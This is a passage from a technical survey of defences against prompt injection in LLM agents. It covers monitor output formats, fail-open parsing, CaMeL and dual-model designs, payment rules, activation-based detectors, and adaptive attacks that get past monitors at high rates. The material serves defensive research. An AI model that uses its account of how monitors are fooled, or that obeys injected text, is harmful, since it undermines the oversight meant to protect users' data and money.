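| A date in the six-line grammar given earlier | 3,720,000 | About 22 bits |
| Any text of exactly 200 tokens | 100,000²⁰⁰ | About 3,322 bits |

Restricting the output to a date greatly improves security if the model would otherwise summarise the email. A 200-token summary can hold a detailed instruction to the next model that reads it, but a date is too short for that. The attacker can still supply a wrong date, and can pass on more information by sending more emails if a later part of the system combines the answers.

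*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this idea in a system called FIDES, which labels data by how far to trust it and by how much information its type can carry. A yes/no answer carries less than a choice from a list, and free text has no fixed limit. An operator can let a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted text influence an important action but bar free text from the same source, on the grounds that the yes/no answer lets the untrusted text contribute only one bit.

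That reasoning fails for a monitor, because its one bit decides whether the email gets through, and an attacker only needs to change that bit from "unsafe" to "safe". Limiting the number of outputs protects the programs that receive the verdict from unexpected text, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict is correct. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) makes the general point that such guarantees cover what the decoder can emit, not how the model ranks possible outputs or whether the content is correct.

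*Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, October 2025) reported that hostile text could influence the confidence score it received from an LLM judge in OpenAI's new Guardrails framework. The resulting verdict was well-formed but did not trigger a block.

### Keep the threshold outside the model's text

According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for one of the judges in that framework, the judge outputs whether it would flag the text, along with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The software then compares that score with a threshold the operator sets, which is 0.7 in the example configuration.

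Ordinary software should compare the judge's score with a fixed threshold. The judge should have no role in setting that threshold, and its instructions don't need to mention it. But the judge still produces the score after reading the hostile text, so the threshold offers limited protection.

A written score can also be much less precise than it looks. OpenAI tested several models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, GPT-4.1 caught all the attacks and GPT-5 caught 99.7%, but the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini caught none. When GPT-4.1-mini, the default model, was set to catch at least 90% of the attacks, 96.8% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3%. At the setting needed to catch 95%, only half its alarms were correct, no better than flagging every conversation. The model probably gave many conversations identical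 scores, which left few useful thresholds. These models are old, but an operator should check for the same problem before relying on a threshold to control false alarms.

A program can instead calculate the score from the model's probabilities for the two verdicts, as Biswas did. This gives a finer scale. Text that the model reads cannot set the score directly, but it can still shift the probabilities, as Biswas's added message did.

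The program also has to read the probabilities at the right token. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a monitor that printed two line breaks before its verdict. The researchers read the probabilities at the first token and measured a block rate of zero, although the monitor blocked almost everything. They now report the total probability of the two labels and treat a value well below one as a format failure. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama2-7b-Chat's most probable option at the first token differed from its written answer 51.4% of the time. Some commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and for those a plain "safe" or "unsafe" may be better than a written score that suggests more precision than it has.

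### Treat a missing verdict as a block

A monitor's software needs a rule for handling verdicts it can't read. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a detector that divides a text into segments and has a model judge each one. If the software can't parse the answer for a segment, it records "SAFE". Such a detector can miss an attack that the model recognised if the model gave its answer in the wrong format.

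OpenAI's framework makes similar choices. *Hallucination Detection*, which documents a check for unsupported factual claims, specifies that a malformed answer counts as "not flagged" with a confidence of zero. According to *Quickstart*, the application also continues by default if a check fails to run, for example because the operator mistyped the model's name. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", although network researchers would call it "fail-open". Operators can switch to a strict mode that raises an error instead.

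In Mozilla.ai's software for running gpt-oss-safeguard, the model reasons and then ends with one of two words, according to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. If the software can't find a verdict, it marks the text as invalid and records a parsing failure.

The choice can have a large effect on the miss rate. Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" to 80% of hostile emails and "safe" to 4%, and returns no readable verdict on the other 16%. Blocking the unreadable cases gives a false-negative rate of 4%, while letting them through raises it to 20%. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest sending the model a clear error message and asking it to try again, which is sensible for ordinary structured outputs. For a monitor, each retry gives a hostile email another chance. If the retries were independent and continued until the judge gave a verdict, the false-negative rate would be

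4 / (4 + 80) ≈ 4.8%

The increase is small here, but it would be larger for an email that often prevents a readable verdict. An operator who needs retries to reduce false alarms should limit the number of retries, block the email if they all fail, and measure the miss rate with retries included.

Blocking is practical only if failures are rare on harmless emails. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that one LLM judge's verdicts were unreadable about 24% of the time, while another's almost always parsed. The researchers gave the first judge a reasoning budget of only 128 tokens, and they expect a normal budget would probably remove the problem. They also switched to constrained decoding and decided to stop a rerun if more than 1% of its verdicts were unreadable. An operator can use a similar limit as an alarm, since a sudden rise in unreadable verdicts may mean a software update broke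 the format or somebody is trying to disable the monitor.

An attacker can also exploit the block itself. If the monitor reads two emails together, a hostile one that prevents a verdict will hold up the harmless one too. The operator can then check each email separately to find the cause, but should release only the harmless one for a new summary.

Default values can corrupt the testing of a monitor too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an early system that automatically rewrote a judge's instructions and kept the version that agreed best with human scores. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer had the expected fields, so the software silently recorded every score as 3. Because human scores were mostly close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions. A human audit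 caught the mistake. Test reports should therefore count unreadable verdicts separately, even if the live system treats them as blocks.

### Keep the monitor's reasons away from other models

A written explanation of why a monitor blocked an email helps operators investigate the case, but it can carry text from the hostile email. If the application gives the explanation to the assistant, the attacker's text can reach the assistant despite the block. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token explanation can carry up to 50 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 830 bits, compared with one bit for the verdict.

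The monitor can instead choose from a short list of codes, such as "instruction to an AI system" or "unreadable attachment", and the application can show the user a fixed sentence for each. With eight codes, the monitor can pass on only three bits per verdict. The full explanation can go into a log for security staff, who should remember that the log contains untrusted text. If they use an AI tool to summarise it, that tool will also read the attacker's text.

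Returning an explanation can be useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of a coding agent. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic reduces the risk by not showing this monitor the web pages and files that the agent has read. An email monitor has to read the email, so returning an explanation would be riskier there.

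### Whether to let the model reason first

A judge that may write only one word has no room to work through a difficult case. The developer can let it reason freely and apply the grammar only to the final verdict. The reasoning should come before the verdict, because an explanation that a language model writes afterwards can't affect its answer. The application should read the verdict only from the final field, in case the reasoning quotes an email that contains the word "safe".

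Evidence from other tasks suggests that this can restore lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, and tried to extract the answer even from malformed replies. Their six open-weight models averaged 61.5% correct in free text, 57.3% when asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced the format. Most of the loss came from asking for a format rather than from constrained decoding.

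They then had the models answer freely and put the answer into the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the models think before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. Reddy and colleagues also had models write a free draft before a constrained answer, and the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. If a monitor uses a second call, its draft may contain hostile text, but the grammar still allows only a verdict to leave the monitor.

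Other studies disagree about how much a required format harms accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one that found losses of up to 8.7 percentage points and another that found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Three newer commercial models in Lee and colleagues' tests lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost about 59 points on mathematics when constrained decoding forced it to use XML, another format for records, though it did well with JSON. Which format is required can therefore matter as much as whether one is required at all.

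Mathematics is also a poor guide to monitoring. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model to detect harmful content with and without written reasoning. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 81.35 out of 100 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Generating new reasoning for the same text changed the majority verdict only about 5% of the time, so Na suggests that the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote its reasons. Na acknowledges that the test sets may have been too easy for reasoning to help.

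General-purpose judges may benefit more from explaining their verdicts than monitors trained for one task do. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges comparing answers generally became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. On the harder comparisons, consistency fell most for weaker models, while it stayed the same or improved for the strongest.

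Reasoning can also shift a monitor's mistakes from one kind to the other. The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode first gives a one-token answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to err towards blocking. It reasons only about the actions it flags at this stage. These are the results for the first stage alone and for both together:

| | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
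| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release a blocked action but cannot block a new one, so it could not reduce the number of misses. The two stages also had different instructions about caution, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, they show why a developer who adds reasoning should measure both error rates again. For an email monitor, a fair comparison would set the thresholds so that both versions flag the same share of harmless emails, then count the attacks each one misses.

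## Reducing what the monitor reads and giving decisions to simpler checks

A monitor can't follow instructions in an email it never reads. LangSec's minimal-power principle is that an input language should be only as complex as its job requires. Applied to a whole system, the principle suggests giving the component that makes a decision as little outside text as possible. This extension is an inference, since LangSec's founders wrote about input formats. Its drawback is that a component can't judge text it doesn't receive.

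### Judging the action without the outside text

Claude Code's auto mode already works this way. Anthropic gives its LLM judge only the user's messages and the coding agent's proposed actions. Software removes the outside text, and also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision.

Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address, and the agent obeys. The judge never reads the file, but it receives the agent's command. The user never asked to send passwords to an outside address, so the judge has good reason to block the command. A judge for an email assistant could work the same way. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant proposes to write to a stranger, the judge can detect the mismatch without reading the hostile email.

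When Anthropic also gave the judge the agent's explanations and the material the agent had read, the judge became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A judge that received only the proposed actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

Anthropic's chosen version, the two-stage judge, missed 17% of real dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Those mistakes came from misreading trusted text, so hiding untrusted text from the judge would not prevent them.

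Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer tests that the company ran or commissioned. In one, 1,053 paid testers each received a clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In another, attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, got past auto mode 12% of the time at first and 7% after changes, mainly giving the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Software can look up such facts, so the judge can have more context without reading more text written by outsiders.

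The prompt injection test is weaker evidence of how well the judge works. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, or about two of 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The monitor therefore had almost nothing to catch. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model.

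Results can be much worse when the user's wishes are unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 ambiguous cases where the miss rate was 81%. Many risky changes in the test never reached the judge.

The withheld text matters most when the user's request depends on it. If the user says "do whatever Priya needs for Thursday", a judge that can't read Priya's email can't tell whether she asked for a room booking. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a real search or made it up. A judge of actions also won't stop a false summary, because the user asked to be shown a summary.

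A proposed action can still carry outside text to the judge, for example when the assistant quotes an email in its reply. A developer could show the judge only the recipient and attachment names, but then the judge couldn't assess what the reply reveals.

Anthropic also runs a separate monitor that scans files and web pages for injected instructions. That monitor has to read hostile text, but it can only add a warning for the agent, so an attacker who fools it gains no authority to act.

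### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Under auto mode, the agent still reads hostile text and proposes actions afterwards. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing those jobs between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

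1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

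A hostile email can take over the quarantined model and make it write a false summary, but that model can't send anything. Willison allowed one exception to the separation. The quarantined model may return a category from a fixed list, as long as software checks the answer before passing it on.

Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary could also persuade the user to do something harmful, such as pasting private data into a website.

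### Passing numbers and choices between the models

Some tasks are impossible if the model that acts learns nothing from the outside text. A coding agent can't fix a bug without some information from the bug report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extended Willison's exception to four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and choices from a fixed list. They tested the idea on three agents:

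| Agent | What the reading model may pass on | Tasks completed, before → after | Attacks that succeeded, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of suggested time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing bugs | Type of bug, files, line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

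The first two agents lost nothing because a few numbers or time slots captured what mattered. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues say is because the wording of the reports matters. They also had to experiment to find a workable set of fields for the bug reports.

The type must also limit how much data a value can hold. A whole number of unlimited length can encode any text, and a capable model might decode it. Jacob and colleagues' argument that a whole number cannot contain an instruction therefore requires a limit on the number's length. They limit the length of lists for a similar reason. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) goes further by requiring a minimum and a maximum for every number. If a task needs free text, its system shows the user the question, the source and the proposed answer, and passes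 the answer on only if the user approves it.

If the reader's list of allowed outputs is short enough, the developer can calculate how much influence an attacker still has. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports using a reader that can return only one of three words. A hostile page can take over the reader, but it gains at most log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits of influence per call, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more.

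False values still get through, because a seller's rival can write a review that gets a score of 0 without including any instruction. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median score, which limits how much one reviewer can change the result. Suppose five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and a false review turns one of the 9s into a 0. The average drops from 8.2 to 6.4, but the median stays at 8. Somebody who writes most of the reviews can still choose the median, and an email assistant often has only one message, so a median doesn't help it.

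### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

The dual-model pattern has a weakness that types alone don't fix. If the quarantined model extracts an address from a hostile email, it can return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the user's document there without reading an injected instruction. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it.

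In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. **Write the program.** The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
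2. **Run it.** A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out each line. Nothing in the email can add a line.
3. **Extract the address.** The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. **Tag the values.** The interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains that they record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
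5. **Check each action.** Before the interpreter uses a tool, a fixed policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the action. Here it could permit a known address and ask the user about any other.

The fifth step catches the false address that the dual-model pattern would have accepted. It does so without judging whether the email looks hostile.

Two papers report that CaMeL stops all or nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks, but they differ on how much ordinary work the assistant can still finish. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a rival system, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run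 the comparison, so the 30% completion rate may understate what CaMeL can do.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and update the policies, and that users who must approve too many actions will stop paying attention. Anthropic's figures support the second concern. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands did worse as their sessions went on. A policy that often requires the user's approval therefore gives much weaker protection than one that can be applied automatically.

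### Where the separation breaks down

CaMeL protects one assistant, but developers increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first fetched job applications from a database, the second summarised them, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, an instruction hidden in the database made the third agent send the applicants' details to an outsider.

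Every agent had followed its own rules, but untrusted text became trusted as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% is weak evidence of safety, because the attack on the three agents exploited a design flaw that a set of ready-made attacks hardly revealed. With the separate channels, agents also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was smaller with more capable models.

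False information can affect which part of a fixed plan runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model writes a plan with many branches, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". When they placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the reading model reported it as real, and the agent clicked on it by following a branch already in the plan. Checks that compared the screen with the page's code, or consulted a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks.

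The agent also completed fewer tasks under this design. Foerster and colleagues report that it kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks in that comparison, or 28%.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL and the dual-model pattern belong to a larger family. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns that share the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can follow this rule with current models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

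| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Outside text can change what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can get a false answer about itself |
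| Dual model | The acting model handles outside text only by name | The named value can be false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Outside text can still change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The prompt still determines which information the system looks up |

The last pattern deals with users who are hostile or have pasted in hostile text, while the others mainly deal with text from outsiders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file may be wrongly included, but the attacker could also have got a file included by supplying a real invoice. The hostile file can't make the agent send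 other files to a stranger.

### A payment rule and a dishonest invoice

The accounts department then has to decide which invoices to pay, and some of that decision needs no language model. Von Hippel and Miyazono call for rules that software can enforce on tools, such as a ban on deleting anything from a database or a limit of 100 weather queries per second. Such rules are well suited to checking recipients and amounts.

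Rules often come from several places, and Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, give a simple way to combine them. An action needs permission from every policy, any policy can forbid it, and the strictest limit applies. Suppose the company allows payments to Ash, Birch and Cedar of up to £5,000 each. A manager asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices from Birch and Dogwood, up to £2,000 each. The permitted recipients and amount are

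{Ash, Birch, Cedar} ∩ {Birch, Dogwood} = {Birch}

min(£5,000, £2,000) = £2,000

The assistant reads an invoice and proposes to pay Birch £1,950. A program can check the proposed payment exactly, and no wording in the invoice can change the result. Rajagopalan and Rao also prove that permissions can shrink but never grow when the assistant delegates the task, provided every further step combines policies in this way.

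The developer has to choose carefully what the program compares. If the rule checks only the name "Birch" and the assistant takes the account number from the invoice, anyone can write an invoice in Birch's name and receive the money. The program should look up the account number in the company's own records.

Even then, the rule can't verify that Birch did the work. An invoice for £1,950 can satisfy every condition even if every detail in it is false. The company could have the program compare the invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record, which would force a dishonest supplier to falsify more documents or mislead more people. But the program would only check whether the records agree, and all of them could be wrong.

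A rule can still limit the damage from an invoice it can't judge. With only a limit on each payment, ten false invoices for £1,950 each would cost £19,500. If the company also limits Birch to £6,000 a month, the program will pay three of them, for £5,850, and refuse the fourth. An LLM judge can look for suspicious invoices within those limits, and the company knows the most that the judge's mistakes could cost. However, the program will also refuse an honest invoice for urgent work if it exceeds the limit.

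### When to withdraw a tool and what to approve

Fixed rules can also depend on what the assistant has already read. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) studies agents that make a plan before they read outside text. Dongol compares a real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and rules, but whose model never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure in this sense if it leaks only what the imaginary one could also leak.

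Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The result holds for any plan, as long as each injection causes a single action and when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or earlier refusals. For the email assistant, the software would disable sending before it opens the first message. That would stop the attack on the office worker who only wanted a summary, regardless of how a monitor classified the email.

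The software has to act before the assistant reads the email, because otherwise an injected instruction can take effect first. The rule therefore doesn't work for tasks that require sending a reply after reading an email. Dongol notes that a system that refuses every action would also meet the standard, so a developer has to test separately whether the assistant can still do its work.

A user's approval lets the assistant use a tool later, but it must cover the specific action the user wants. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the software records only that the assistant may send one message. An injected instruction can use that permission to send her private data. If the software records the exact recipient and text, it will block any other message. The approved reply might still go out slightly early, and an attacker who watches the timing could learn whether it matched a piece of private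 data, but this leak is far smaller.

Dongol's results cover information leaks but not other harmful actions. A payment to a dishonest supplier may reveal nothing secret, so the company would still need its payment limits.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

When an assistant has to read free text and act on it, a developer may want a monitor that can't follow instructions. A small classifier is the simplest choice, though it may react to the vocabulary of attacks instead of their meaning, as Biswas's tests showed. A newer kind of detector examines the numbers inside the protected model as that model processes the text. This also avoids parser differentials, because the detector and the protected model work from the same tokens.

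*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared five of these methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The study used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs, and separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it did not. Each score below is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

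| Detector | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: not obeyed | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-Lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role Confusion | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield learns from examples to tell inputs with an injection from those without, and J-Lens looks for concepts related to attacks. Both did better on attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy both for the detector to recognise and for the model to reject. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted instruction, and it did best on attacks that worked. Choudhary and colleagues had suggested this use of attention when they advised against known-answer detection.

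A developer who relies on overall scores can therefore choose the wrong detector. Across all the attacks on Gemma, PIShield scored 0.94 and Attention Tracker 0.71, but Attention Tracker scored higher on the attacks whose instructions Gemma followed. A developer might combine a detector of each kind, although Gupta and Tembey did not test this.

Other studies they cite also distinguish noticing an attack from resisting it. One examined 634 cases in which a detector had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. In another study, called BASIS, an injection detector was perfect at identifying whether an injection was present but scored only 0.71 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A detector trained to predict success scored 0.95.

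These methods need access to the model's internal activity, which many commercial services don't provide. Four of the five can give a score before the model writes anything, so a developer could stop it from responding, but J-Lens as tested also needed part of the response. The evidence is also early, since Gupta and Tembey used only two fairly small models and one prompt format. They strengthened some attacks against the models but not against the detectors. Differences in wording or length might explain part of the pattern.

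The detectors also look for instructions or their influence, so they have little to detect in a dishonest invoice, because the assistant that pays it is doing what its user asked.

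## Measuring the monitor against an attacker who knows its design

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 known attacks and it catches 99. The false-negative rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers the attack it missed can reuse it and succeed every time. A fixed test set measures the average miss rate across its attacks, whereas a real attacker can write something new, see what happens and revise it until it works. Developers also tend to train monitors on the same public attacks that appear in the tests, so a low miss rate may only mean that the monitor recognises familiar examples.

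Security researchers therefore prefer to test defences with adaptive attacks. They usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Someone attacking an email monitor would know its model and instructions, but not a random marker that the application picks for each email.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

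In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this standard to twelve published defences. Most were meant to stop prompt injection. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The researchers used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would help most.
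- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding the ones that score well.
- A search attack has a language model rewrite promising earlier attempts, while a second model scores the results from 1 to 10.
- In a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand and watched how the assistant responded.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to work best. The table compares the success rates of fixed attacks and the automated adaptive attacks. The monitors and MELON were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

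| Type of defence | Defences | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | More than 95% |
| Training against attacks | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 2% for Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Monitors that screen text | ProtectAI, Prompt-Guard-2, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% | 71% to 94% |
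| Checks that rely on a secret | DataSentinel, MELON | Near zero | 89% for MELON, every case for DataSentinel |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally kept each defence's original benchmark. But every type of defence did far worse against attackers who could revise their attacks.

### How much the monitors helped

The more detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the benefits and drawbacks of each monitor. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and the assistant then carried it out.

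| Monitor | Fixed attacks | Search attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 26% | 94% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 58.8% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 39.2% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 57.7% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39.2% |

PIGuard held up best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep this advantage if an operator adjusted it to reduce false alarms to an acceptable number.

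The results for GPT-5 Mini show how a fixed test can make a monitor look more effective than it is. None of the fixed attacks worked on this model even without a monitor, so a monitor that did nothing would also have had a perfect record. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a monitor and 49% with PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues found that the attacks still got through when they combined several monitors. They don't give a success rate for the combinations, so it is unclear how much extra work the additional monitors made for the attacker. They do consider monitors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

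DataSentinel uses known-answer detection, and Choudhary and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can make its detection model return the secret. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack also made the protected model carry out a different task, with more than 80% accuracy. The attacker did badly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and improved rapidly, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that DataSentinel was secure.

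MELON runs the assistant twice on the same outside text, once with the user's request and once with a request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON treats the text as containing an injected instruction. The flaw is that this relies on an instruction having the same effect whatever the user asked for. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with knowledge of its design. Keeping the design secret would therefore have given limited protection.

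### People and automated search

The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 attempts on each. At least one person succeeded in every scenario.

This comparison favours the people, because many of them started independently on each scenario while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who can run only one kind of test will learn something from an automated attack, but if the monitor withstands it, that doesn't prove that people would also fail.

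The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a monitor and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt-Guard-2. The monitor probably did not help the attackers. Participants differed in skill, and some sent many poor attempts. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many tries, is a more useful measure.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence secure. They also set out to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be for a real attacker to break it. Their search attack received the monitor's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider usually wouldn't have. They left out CaMeL and similar systems because, in those systems, outside text can't change a plan the assistant has already made.

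### Results since October 2025

Newer models are harder to attack but not immune. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) gave an automated attacker four independent attempts at each task. At least one attempt succeeded against GPT-5 in 30% of cases. Attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so testing a system only with attacks developed on other models can make it look safer than it is.

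A November 2026 study from Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a model's measured resistance depends on the attacker. Its 16 AI agents shared notes while they looked for attacks in 100 scenarios. The models under attack had no outside monitors. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant, withstood every attack by weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, it withstood 87% within 150 attempts and 66% within the full budget of 320.

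There is also recent evidence about a monitor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from real websites and trained a small classifier monitor on them. It blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original injections. They then gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the protected model:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
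|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The monitor slowed the attacker down, which could help if an operator can notice and block them after a few failures, but it did little against an attacker who could keep trying.

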